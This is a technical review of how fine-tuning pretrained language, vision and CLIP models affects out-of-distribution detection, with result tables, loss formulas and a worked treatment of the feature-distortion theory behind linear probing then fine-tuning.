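In *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on in-distribution text without class labels, and detection improved for both new intents and new sources.

Their detector reads all 12 layers of the network, because no single layer worked best everywhere. BERT's top layer was best for detecting text from other collections when SST was familiar, while its bottom layer was best on CLINC150. For each layer $\ell$, the method computes a label-free squared Mahalanobis distance $M_\ell(x)$. It then learns a weight for each layer from the familiar data alone and uses the weighted sum as the measure of unfamiliarity:

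$$A(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{12} w_\ell\,M_\ell(x)$$

Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of adaptation. One continues BERT-style pretraining on the familiar text by hiding words and training the network to predict them. The other trains the network to distinguish familiar sentences from an equal number of sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of books. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Adaptation | BERT, CLINC150 | BERT, SST | RoBERTa, CLINC150 | RoBERTa, SST |
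|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 76.7 | 93.3 | 78.6 | 99.8 |
| Predicting hidden words | 77.8 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 99.9 |
| Familiar against general text | 81.2 | 97.0 | 80.5 | 99.2 |
| Both | 82.1 | 98.1 | 84.4 | 99.9 |

Most of BERT's gain came from the task of comparing familiar text with general text. This task rewards the network for keeping whatever distinguishes the familiar text, including its style and source, which a sentiment classifier can ignore. It also resembles outlier exposure because the network trains on text from elsewhere, although none of that text comes from the test collections.

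Continuing to train a model on word prediction does not lastingly preserve its out-of-distribution detection if the model is then fine-tuned for classification. Uppaal and colleagues tested this sequence as one of their fine-tuning objectives. After ten epochs of classification, the model accepted 35.2% of RTE texts, compared with 28.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

Models adapted without labels are still much worse at detecting new intents than models fine-tuned with them. Barkley and colleagues later got better results with a frozen Qwen3 model.

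### Contrastive fine-tuning

If a developer needs a classifier, changing the training loss can reduce the damage. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, added a loss that pulls texts of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. For a text $i$ with features $h_i$, let $P(i)$ be the other texts of its class in the training batch and $N(i)$ the texts of other classes. The two parts of the loss are

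$$L_{\text{pos}}=\sum_i\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\lVert h_i-h_p\rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{neg}}=\sum_i\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{n\in N(i)}\max\big(0,\;\xi-\lVert h_i-h_n\rVert^2\big)$$

The margin $\xi$ is the largest squared distance between two texts of the same class in the batch. If $\xi$ is 4, two texts of different classes at a squared distance of 1 add a penalty of 3, while a pair at a squared distance of 5 adds nothing. Training stops pushing two texts of different classes apart once they are farther apart than any same-class pair in the batch.

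Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each of four classification datasets, two of them for sentiment, and tested it on text from other tasks. With the Mahalanobis distance, adding a contrastive loss during fine-tuning lowered the mean FPR95 from 7.3% to 1.7% and left classification accuracy almost unchanged. FPR95 fell most on SST-2, from 18.3% to 0.6%. A more common contrastive loss, which compares only the angles between feature vectors, instead raised the mean from 7.3% to 10.5%.

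The comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning, not the frozen model. When Uppaal and colleagues added the frozen model to the comparison on 20 Newsgroups, using the base-sized RoBERTa, the contrastive method's FPR95 ranged from 0.5% to 38.3%, so the frozen model was still better overall. Chen and colleagues got similar results, with the margin loss lowering the fine-tuned model's mean error on new sources from 81.0% to 51.7% but raising it on new classes from 33.9% to 37.6%.

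New classes from the same collection remained hard to detect. Zhou and colleagues held out one class at a time from 20 Newsgroups and from a set of questions sorted by type. The margin loss raised AUROC by only about one point on each, and no method reached 80%.

### Training a small fraction of the weights

Full fine-tuning of a large language model takes a lot of computing resources, so developers often freeze its weights and train a small number of additional ones. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains two thin matrices, which contain far fewer numbers than the original weight matrix, and adds their product to it. Adapters are small trainable modules inserted in each layer, and prefix-tuning adds trainable vectors that the attention operation processes along with the text.

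*Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared these methods on six models, from the small GPT-2 to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The researchers used CLINC150 and Banking77, a set of customer requests to a bank from which they held out some intents as unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC of the energy score in per cent. The last three methods train about 1% as many weights as the model contains.

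| Method | GPT-2 small, CLINC150 | GPT-J, CLINC150 | GPT-2 small, Banking77 | GPT-J, Banking77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 83.0 | 91.9 | 73.0 | 89.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 96.8 | 98.4 | 90.1 | 93.7 |
| LoRA | 96.1 | 98.5 | 91.4 | 95.3 |
| Adapters | 95.8 | 98.5 | 91.3 | 95.4 |
| Prefix-tuning | 97.0 | 98.6 | 92.1 | 94.4 |

For both models in the table, a linear probe on frozen features did clearly worse than every other method, which fits the earlier results on new intents. Cho and colleagues conclude that the lighter methods are more robust than full fine-tuning when the model is large enough. The advantage is small, at most 0.2 points for GPT-J on CLINC150 and 0.7 to 1.7 points on Banking77, and it doesn't always hold. On GPT-Neo, prefix-tuning scored 89.0% on CLINC150, slightly below the linear probe's 89.4%, while full fine-tuning scored 98.0%.

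This experiment can't test whether training fewer weights preserves the general features that full fine-tuning discards. Both datasets are used to measure detection of new intents, which depends mostly on task features, and the energy score uses the classifier's outputs. A proper test would need text from a new source and a distance score.

### Larger language models

In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023), Liu, Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Every frozen model had an AUROC of at least 99% with both distance scores they tried when SST-2 or 20 Newsgroups was the familiar data and text from other tasks was the unfamiliar data. Model size made no difference because even the smallest model's scores were nearly perfect.

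New intents within one domain were harder to detect. Liu and colleagues treated half of the banking intents in CLINC150 as unfamiliar, then did the same with the travel intents. They used a distance based on the angle between feature vectors. The frozen 7-billion-parameter model accepted 58.7% of unfamiliar banking requests and 73.8% of unfamiliar travel requests as familiar, while the 65-billion-parameter version accepted 20.0% and 7.6%. A large enough frozen model can therefore separate new intents fairly well without task training, which weakens the rule that new classes require fine-tuning.

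Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning still improved the detection of new intents considerably. They used LoRA and trained the model to write the class name as text, without a separate classification layer. Detection stayed stable as training continued, whereas in RoBERTa it declined steadily. They suggest this is because writing a label is close to the next-word prediction used in pretraining, so fine-tuning changes the features less.

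No similar before-and-after test on a language model from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published. The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* still relies on Liu and colleagues to explain how fine-tuning affects detection, and Barkley and colleagues tested Qwen3 only with its weights frozen.

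## Image and image-text models tested before and after fine-tuning

Studies of image models also disagree about fine-tuning. In 2021, Fort and colleagues concluded that a pretrained ViT needs fine-tuning to detect near shifts well. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning DINOv2 made detection worse on three of four test sets. In 2026, Barkley and colleagues came close to the 2021 result with a frozen model.

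### Frozen and fine-tuned image models

Fort and colleagues illustrate the effect of fine-tuning with a two-dimensional plot of three classes. Sunflowers and turtles are familiar classes from CIFAR-100, and cars are an unfamiliar class from CIFAR-10. The frozen ViT's features separate sunflowers from turtles, but the Mahalanobis distance doesn't clearly mark the cars as outliers until the model is fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The plot is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the full test by Ren and colleagues, where fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 67.2% to 94.4%.

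Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a base-sized DINOv2 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested out-of-distribution detection with the nearest-neighbour score before and after. All figures are percentages.

| Unfamiliar images | FPR95, frozen | FPR95, fine-tuned | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 3.0 | 5.7 | 98.3 | 97.7 |
| SUN | 36.0 | 36.4 | 91.5 | 90.2 |
| Places | 42.8 | 43.3 | 88.9 | 88.2 |
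| Textures | 35.3 | 28.0 | 91.1 | 92.7 |

FPR95 nearly doubled on iNaturalist and rose very slightly on SUN and Places, but it fell on Textures by more than those three increases combined. Average FPR95 therefore fell by about one point, while average AUROC fell by less than half a point. Overall, detection is better described as nearly unchanged than as having declined, which is how Zhao and colleagues describe it. Fine-tuning also raised classification accuracy from 81.7% to 86.0%.

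They fine-tuned fairly gently, training a linear probe for three epochs and then the whole network for 40. They used the usual classification loss, the Adam optimiser, batches of 1,024 images and a weight decay of 0.05. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule down to one millionth, and each layer's rate was 0.75 times that of the layer above it, so the first layer of a 12-layer network has about 4% of the last layer's rate. The appendix doesn't give the peak learning rate, which matters because Müller and Hein found that tripling the rate could ruin a ViT's detection of synthetic images while barely changing its accuracy.

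On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Barkley and colleagues compare their frozen large DINOv3, which scored 94.3%, with a fine-tuned model from 2021 that scored 96.2%. The 2021 model was a base-sized ViT with a convolutional front end. Fort and colleagues also fine-tuned a large ViT, which is closer in size to the DINOv3 and scored 98.0%. It put 2.0% of familiar-unfamiliar pairs in the wrong order, compared with 5.7% for the frozen DINOv3. On this test, fine-tuning an older model still gives clearly better detection, although it requires class labels.

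### Why the results differ

Better backbones explain much of why frozen models have improved. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar, Barkley and colleagues' ReSCOPED scored 75.9% on a frozen supervised ViT, 81.9% on DINO, 89.4% on DINOv2 and 91.9% on DINOv3, all base-sized. It reached 96.9% on the large DINOv3. Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned base ViT scored 98.4% on the same pair, so fine-tuning now has much less room to help. Part of the rise comes from the detector, since the label-free Mahalanobis distance scored 86.9% on the supervised ViT. Better backbones can explain why fine-tuning adds little, but not why it would make detection worse.

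Zhao and colleagues blame the number of classes, arguing that as classes are added, the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar images becomes more complicated and harder to learn from limited data. They don't test this directly, because they don't report results for both frozen and fine-tuned models on a smaller set of classes. Geng and Chen (2024), in *Model Reprogramming Outperforms Fine-tuning on Out-of-distribution Data in Text-Image Encoders*, found that fine-tuning can do harm with only ten classes. When they fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights on CIFAR-10, its average FPR95 rose from 25.0% to 42.9%. Having more classes may still make the problem worse.

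The studies also differ in the kind of shift they test, with Fort and colleagues mainly using a near shift and Zhao and colleagues comparing results on four far-shift datasets. In the text experiments, fine-tuning improved detection of new classes and worsened detection of new sources. The image results tend to follow the same pattern, although fine-tuning helped on Textures, which is a far shift.

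The choice of score has a larger effect. Zhao and colleagues' main table gives results for three more scores on a DINOv2 model. This is presumably the fine-tuned model, since the nearest-neighbour results are identical. The table below compares these results with the frozen model's, averaged over the four test sets.

| Score | FPR95, frozen (%) | FPR95, fine-tuned (%) | AUROC, frozen (%) | AUROC, fine-tuned (%) |
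|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 29.3 | 28.3 | 92.7 | 92.2 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 40.9 | 48.1 | 89.4 | 87.3 |
| Maximum logit | 41.7 | 46.2 | 89.1 | 84.7 |
| Energy | 52.0 | 52.3 | 86.8 | 82.1 |

The three scores that depend on the classifier lost between two and five points of AUROC, while the nearest-neighbour score barely changed. Most of the damage was therefore to the classifier's confidence. With maximum softmax probability (MSP), the error on iNaturalist rose from 9.1% to 25.0%, a far larger increase than any in the nearest-neighbour results.

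The training recipe matters even more. Zhao and colleagues' Mixture of Feature Experts replaces DINOv2's last block with several copies of it. They sort the 1,000 classes into groups by meaning and feature similarity. A small router sends each image to one copy, which learns to tell apart the classes in its own group and to put images from all other groups into one extra class. This trains each copy to reject images, much as outlier exposure does, but with only familiar data.

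They combined the experts with a version of mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels. Ordinary mixup made DINOv2's feature vectors longer and hurt detection. Their version blends less strongly for classes that the model already recognises well, and it penalises long vectors. Adding the penalty reduced the average FPR95 from 30.4%, which was worse than the frozen model, to 23.9%. The experts alone gave 22.6%, and combining them with the modified mixup gave 17.0%.

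The combined method beat the frozen model on all four test sets, by 18 points on Places and a fraction of a point on iNaturalist. It also classified ImageNet slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't always harm DINOv2, because the backbone, the familiar data and the score were the same throughout.

### Learning a prompt for CLIP

A developer can adapt CLIP to a task without changing the weights of either encoder. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (Ming and Li, 2023) compares four such methods, using 16 training images per class.

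CoOp replaces the words around a class name, such as "a photo of a", with vectors $v_1,\dots,v_M$ that it learns from the training images. The prompt for class $k$ is

$$t_k=[v_1,\dots,v_M,w_k]$$

where $w_k$ is the embedding of the class name. Ming and Li used $M=4$. CoCoOp also trains a small network that adjusts these vectors for each image. Tip-Adapter stores the features of the training images and adds an image's similarity to them to its similarity to the class names, without any training. Tip-Adapter-F then trains the stored features.

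In the next table, the familiar data are Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of varied objects. The figures are FPR95 percentages, averaged over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

| Method | MSP | Highest similarity | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 17.9 | 38.0 | 15.3 |
| Tip-Adapter | 16.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 20.1 | 14.8 | 6.1 |
| CoOp | 26.7 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| CoCoOp | 19.1 | 5.9 | 5.0 |

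CoOp cut the error by more than half with the Maximum Concept Matching (MCM) score but raised it by half with MSP. The two scores differ only in temperature, which MCM sets for the dataset and MSP leaves at CLIP's default of 0.01. The error probably rose with MSP because CoOp's training loss uses the same softmax probability as MSP. Training pushes that probability towards 1 on familiar images but doesn't keep it low on unfamiliar ones.

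Fine-tuning sometimes improved MSP. On a dataset of pet breeds, CoOp lowered its error from 28.0% to 15.6%. On car models, MSP's error rose from 14.6% to 17.9%, even though the fine-tuned model could separate cars from plants and scenery almost perfectly. Using the highest similarity instead of MSP, it accepted fewer than 0.1% of unfamiliar images, as it had before tuning.

Ming and Li also measured the angles between images and their closest class prompts. Prompt learning moved the prompts closer to the familiar images and farther from the unfamiliar ones, but only by a few degrees. With ImageNet as the familiar data, CoOp combined with MCM gave an average FPR95 of 37.7%, slightly better than the 38.2% that Ming and colleagues reported for a much larger, untuned CLIP model.

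### Background regions as outliers

A prompt learned by CoOp can pick up irrelevant details. If the training photographs of a dog breed often show grass, the prompt may also match grass, and the model can then mistake an unfamiliar image with a lawn for a familiar one. *LoCoOp* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses these backgrounds as outliers in training, so it needs no separate outlier images.

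CLIP's image encoder produces features for a grid of 14 by 14 regions as well as for the whole image. LoCoOp compares each region with all 1,000 ImageNet class prompts. If the image's true class is not among the region's 200 best matches, the method treats the region as background. The loss for such a region $j$ is

$$L=L_{\text{CoOp}}-\lambda H(p_j)$$

where $L_{\text{CoOp}}$ is the ordinary classification loss for the whole image, $p_j$ is the region's probabilities over the classes, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. The entropy $H$ is highest when the probabilities are all equal, so training moves the prompts until the background matches no class better than another. As in CoOp, only the prompt vectors change.

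Miyai and colleagues tested two scores, MCM and GL-MCM, on the same four unfamiliar datasets. GL-MCM adds the score of the best-matching region to the MCM score of the whole image. The table gives average FPR95 and classification accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Training images per class | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, GL-MCM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 0 | 42.8 | 35.5 | 67.0 |
| CoOp | 1 | 44.8 | 36.6 | 66.2 |
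| LoCoOp | 1 | 40.2 | 33.5 | 66.9 |
| CoOp | 16 | 36.8 | 30.7 | 72.1 |
| LoCoOp | 16 | 34.0 | 28.7 | 71.7 |

With one image per class, CoOp did worse than no tuning, so even light tuning can hurt detection. LoCoOp improved on average with one image per class, but its MCM error on iNaturalist rose from 30.9% without tuning to 38.5%. With 16 images, that error fell to 23.1%. LoCoOp classified images slightly less accurately than CoOp, plausibly because it learns to ignore backgrounds, and grass in the background does help to identify a dog.

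For comparison, Miyai and colleagues list detectors made by fine-tuning the same CLIP weights on the full ImageNet training set. With the nearest-neighbour score, such a model had an FPR95 of 42.2%, about the same as zero-shot MCM. Its accuracy was 79.6%, well above the best prompt-learning result.

### Changing the input instead of the weights

Geng and Chen left all of CLIP's weights alone and trained changes to its inputs, an approach called model reprogramming. Their method resizes each image $X$, surrounds it with a blank border and fills the border with a learned pattern:

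$$\psi(X)=U(X)+\tanh(W\odot M)$$

$U$ resizes and pads the image, $W$ holds the learned values, and $M$ is 1 in the border and 0 over the picture. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the learned values change only the border, which is the same for every image. For text, the method learns a new table of token embeddings and a vector to add to each embedding.

A second version, the residual reprogrammer, mixes the new features with CLIP's original ones:

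$$F(x)=(1-\alpha)\,f(\psi(x))+\alpha f(x)$$

It does the same for the text features. At $\alpha=1$ it is ordinary zero-shot CLIP, and at $\alpha=0$ it is the plain reprogrammer.

Geng and Chen compared these with several kinds of fine-tuning, using MSP throughout. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet columns each show FPR95 as a percentage, averaged over four unfamiliar datasets. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models.

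| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 25.0 | 63.7 | 59.4 |
| Linear probe | 32.4 | 69.1 | 72.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 42.9 | 77.6 | 73.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 36.1 | 69.0 | 73.9 |
| CoOp | 42.1 | 69.7 | 70.6 |
| Residual reprogrammer | 21.8 | 65.4 | 72.6 |

The residual reprogrammer was the best of the tuned models on both tasks, and on CIFAR-10 it improved on zero-shot CLIP. On ImageNet it was slightly worse than untuned CLIP at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, but its accuracy was 13 points higher. Most of the protection against worse detection on ImageNet came from mixing in the original features, since the plain reprogrammer, which lacks this step, had an FPR95 of 70.1%, no better than a linear probe.

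Geng and Chen attribute the losses to fine-tuning that distorts CLIP's features, but distortion can't be the whole explanation. A linear probe leaves the features unchanged and still raised the error on CIFAR-10 by seven points. CoOp also keeps both encoders frozen, yet it did almost as badly there as full fine-tuning. An experiment that uses only MSP can't distinguish the effect of damaged features from that of an overconfident classifier.

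Their accuracy results don't settle the question either. They tested the CIFAR-10 models on STL-10, which contains images of the same kinds of object from another source. Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy there from 97.4% to 55.9%, while a linear probe kept it at 96.3%, which fits the distortion explanation. But CoOp also lowered it, to 68.9%, without changing the image features.

The choice of score also explains most of the apparent conflict over CoOp. On ImageNet, CoOp raised the error by six points in Geng and Chen's tests and lowered it by six in those of Miyai and colleagues. The two groups used CLIP models with different patch sizes, but it probably matters more that one used MSP and the other MCM. Ming and Li got both outcomes from a single model by switching between these scores.

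### Recent methods that keep the original model

Work in 2026 still keeps the pretrained model alongside the tuned one, as GNOME does for text. In *Beyond Raw Similarity*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026) argue that adapting CLIP discards the geometry that made its similarities meaningful. That claim may be too strong for prompt learning, which moved features by only a few degrees in Ming and Li's measurements.

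MM-Log keeps an original and an adapted version of both the image side and the text side. It compares each image version with each text version, then combines the four similarities into one score. Its developers prove that this score falls when the original and adapted versions disagree. The disagreement therefore lowers the score of an unfamiliar image that only the adapted model matches to a familiar class. A detector that uses only the adapted model cannot measure this disagreement.

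In *TTL*, Ye, Liao and colleagues (2026) instead adapt the text side of CLIP during testing. Their method learns from test images it classifies as unfamiliar and filters out the less reliable ones. They report the best results so far on two standard benchmarks. Like InterNeg, the method learns from the same images it is tested on, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of a detector fixed before testing.

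## Theory of how fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known explanation of how fine-tuning can do harm. It uses a mathematical model of a very small network to prove that fine-tuning can spoil the network's predictions on shifted data even when pretraining has already given it the right features. The theorem is about accuracy under shift, so applying it to detection takes further assumptions.

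### A network with two linear layers

The network computes $f(x)=v^{\top}Bx$. The matrix $B$ turns an input of $d$ numbers into $k$ features, and the final layer $v$ combines the features into one prediction. The true rule has the same form, $y=v_\star^{\top}B_\star x$, and pretraining produced a matrix $B_0$ close to $B_\star$. Linear probing trains only $v$, while fine-tuning trains both $v$ and $B$, with $v$ starting at zero or at random values. Both methods reduce the squared error by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

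The training inputs cover only some directions in the input space. Kumar and colleagues give typical sizes of 10,000 input dimensions, 100 features and 5,000 directions covered by the training data. The shifted data vary in every direction, including those the training data don't cover.

If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ holds the correct answers, the gradient for the feature matrix is

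$$\nabla_B \hat L=2v\,(XB^{\top}v-Y)^{\top}X$$

For any direction $u$ orthogonal to all the training inputs, $Xu=0$, so fine-tuning never changes $Bu$. The features change only along directions present in the training data, but the final layer, which adjusts to those changed features, applies to every input. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change "feature distortion."

### A worked example

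Suppose the true rule is $y=x_1+x_2$, the single pretrained feature is also $x_1+x_2$, and the only training input is (1, 0), with label 1. The network computes $v(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$, and pretraining has set $b_1=b_2=1$.

Linear probing leaves both coefficients alone and learns $v=1$. It therefore predicts 1 on the new input (0, 1), which is right.

Fine-tuning starts from $v=0$ and can change $b_1$ but not $b_2$, because $x_2$ is zero in the training input. With the error written as $e=vb_1-1$, gradient flow gives

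$$\frac{dv}{dt}=-2e\,b_1,\qquad \frac{db_1}{dt}=-2e\,v,\qquad \frac{db_2}{dt}=0$$

Training changes $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ by equal amounts, so $v^2-b_1^2$ stays at its starting value of −1. Training ends when $vb_1=1$. Combining the two conditions gives $v^4+v^2-1=0$, so $v=0.786$ and $b_1=1.272$. The trained network fits the training input exactly but predicts only 0.786 on (0, 1).

Stopping early makes this worse, because the prediction on (0, 1) equals $v$, which rises from 0 to 0.786 during training. If $v$ reached 1, $b_1$ would be 1.414, and the prediction on the training input would be too high. A better starting weight reduces the distortion. Starting from $v=0.5$, fine-tuning ends at $v=0.832$. Starting from the probed weight of 1, the training error is already zero, so the weights don't change.

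### The theorem

Kumar and colleagues prove that the same conflict arises in the general model. At every time $t$ during fine-tuning, the mean squared error on shifted data, $L_{\text{ood}}$, satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(t)}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^{\perp})}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min\big(\varphi,\;\varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert\big)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

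The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^{\top}$ over the shifted data. Its smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}$ is positive when those data vary in every direction.
- $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest angle between $R_0$, the input directions that the pretrained features respond to, and $S^{\perp}$, the directions missing from the training data.
- $\varphi^2=|(v_0^{\top}v_\star)^2-(v_\star^{\top}v_\star)^2|$ measures how badly the starting final layer $v_0$ matches the correct one.
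- $w_\star=B_\star^{\top}v_\star$ holds the true rule's weights on the raw inputs, and $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features.

With good features and a poor starting layer, the right-hand side is positive, so fine-tuning never reaches zero error on shifted data. The proof follows the worked example. Features in the missing directions do not change, so good predictions there require $v$ to move close to $v_\star$. But $vv^{\top}-BB^{\top}$ stays constant, as $v^2-b_1^2$ did. A large change in $v$ therefore forces a large change in the features along the training directions, which makes the predictions there wrong.

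Linear probing has no error on shifted data when the pretrained features are perfect, and the ratio of its error to fine-tuning's approaches zero as the features approach perfection. On data from the training distribution, fine-tuning has the lower error if the features are slightly wrong, because only fine-tuning can correct them. If the feature error $\epsilon$ is large, the lower bound on fine-tuning's error on shifted data falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

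### Accuracy on ten shifted datasets

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on real networks: ResNet-50s and a base-sized ViT, pretrained with CLIP or MoCo, a self-supervised method. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the ten shifts, followed by averages. In each shift, the classes stay the same but the images change.

| Test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
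|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classes from STL-10 | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1, a close copy of CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30, new subtypes of 30 classes | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17, new subtypes of 17 animals | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet, from sketches to other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images of other continents | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Average of all ten shifts | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
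| Average on familiar data | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |

Fine-tuning was on average 2 points more accurate than linear probing on familiar data and 7 points less accurate on shifted data. Most of the 7-point loss comes from DomainNet, ImageNet-R (paintings and cartoons, 52.4% for fine-tuning against 70.6% for linear probing), and ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers mislabel, 27.8% against 45.7%). On DomainNet, fine-tuning was also 5 points worse on the familiar sketches, so the shift doesn't explain all of that loss. Fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely replicate the original data.

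Fine-tuning still trailed probing, 61.3% to 67.1%, when the researchers chose the stopping point by accuracy on the shifted data itself, which a developer could not do. With a weaker MoCo model, fine-tuning beat probing on Living-17's shifted images, 71% to 66%, as the theory predicts for poor features.

The evidence on feature movement is less clear. Fine-tuning on Living-17 moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of shifted images moved less, as predicted, but the difference is small. In the linear model, features in directions missing from the training data do not move at all, so real shifted images evidently share many directions with the training images.

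### Linear probing followed by fine-tuning

The theory suggests a simple remedy, which Kumar and colleagues call LP-FT. The developer trains a linear probe, then fine-tunes the whole network starting with the probe as its final layer. In the linear model, LP-FT has no error on shifted data if the pretrained features are perfect. Kumar and colleagues could not prove a similar guarantee for imperfect features, so the main support is experimental. LP-FT was nearly 10 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on shifted data, and it changed the features on Living-17 less than a tenth as much. It also had the highest average accuracy on familiar data. Probing alone did better on only one of the six shifts in the table, Entity-30, and by less than the margin of error.

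Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extend the explanation to transformers. They treat fine-tuning as a small, roughly linear step away from the starting weights, an approximation based on the neural tangent kernel. The features of an input $x$ then change by

$$\phi_{\text{new}}(x)-\phi_0(x)=\eta\sum_i\Theta(x,x_i)\,V_0^{\top}\delta_i$$

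where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\Theta(x,x_i)$ measures how strongly a training step on example $x_i$ affects the features of $x$, $V_0$ is the starting final layer, and $\delta_i$ is the gap between the correct label and the predicted probabilities. Probing reduces $\delta_i$, which agrees with the linear theory. It also makes the final layer much larger. On the sentence-pair dataset RTE, the layer's norm was 0.8 after ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa and 31 after probing. With a large final layer, a small change in the features is enough to change the output. A weight of 30 turns a feature change of 0.1 into a logit change of 3, while a weight of 1 would need a feature change of 3.

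The large layer also makes the classifier overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 64% for LP-FT and 53% for ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing the logits by a suitable temperature lowered these gaps to 14% and 26%, respectively. Rescaling the logits could also affect a detector based on maximum softmax probability (MSP) on tasks with three or more classes, but with two classes, as in RTE, it doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same. The analysis covers only one epoch of training and may not capture later changes.

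Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, dispute that probing first prevents distortion. Their network has a ReLU between its layers, which replaces negative values with zero, and the new task needs one feature that pretraining did not supply. The probe gives the old features the wrong weights because they compensate for the missing one. If the true rule adds two ReLU features at right angles and the network has only one of them, the best weight for that feature on Gaussian inputs is $1+1/\pi\approx1.32$ instead of 1. During full fine-tuning, this weight has to decrease, and the old features change along with it.

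In Boursier and Flammarion's simulation with 20 pretrained features and one new one, LP-FT distorted the old features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. Training the final layer much faster than the feature layer left the old features almost intact, as did penalising movement of the feature layer away from its pretrained weights. They also prove that the faster final layer allows the network to learn the new feature from a number of examples proportional to $d$, however many features it already has. The proof assumes that there are many more input dimensions than features and that the pretrained features are exactly right. In Kumar and colleagues' test on Living-17, by contrast, LP-FT beat both a higher learning rate for the final layer and explicit regularisation. The best method may therefore depend on whether the pretrained network already has the features the task needs.

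How much fine-tuning changes the features also depends on choices made before pretraining. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, study diagonal linear networks, in which the coefficient on each input coordinate is built from its own separate weights. Many settings can fit the fine-tuning data, and they show that training picks the one with the smallest total penalty. If the network's weights were tiny before pretraining, a small coefficient $\beta_d$ on coordinate $d$ has a penalty of about

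$$\frac{\beta_d^2}{2\sqrt{k_d}},\qquad \sqrt{k_d}\approx 2(1+\lambda)\,|\beta_d^{\text{pre}}|+\gamma^2$$

Here $\beta_d^{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained coefficient and $\gamma$ is the size of the final layer when fine-tuning starts. $\lambda$ ranges from −1 to 1 and is lower when the first layer started smaller than the second. Coordinates that mattered in pretraining have a lower penalty, so fine-tuning tends to reuse them. A lower $\lambda$ raises the penalties and favours solutions that use few coordinates, which helps when the new task needs only some of the old features. Two networks with the same pretrained predictions can therefore respond differently to the same fine-tuning. Experiments with ResNets and small transformers showed similar effects on accuracy.

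### From accuracy to detection

None of these theorems covers detection, which needs familiar and unfamiliar inputs to have different features, whether or not the predictions are right. In the worked example, the distortion that spoils the prediction helps detection. The pretrained feature is 1 for both the familiar input (1, 0) and the unfamiliar input (0, 1), so no distance score could separate them. Fine-tuning raises the feature to 1.272 for the familiar input and leaves it at 1 for the unfamiliar one, so a distance score can then tell them apart.

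Distortion harms a distance score only if unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones mainly in ways irrelevant to the labels, such as style or source, and fine-tuning shrinks those differences. In Kumar and colleagues' model, fine-tuning doesn't shrink them, because it leaves features unchanged in directions absent from the fine-tuning data.

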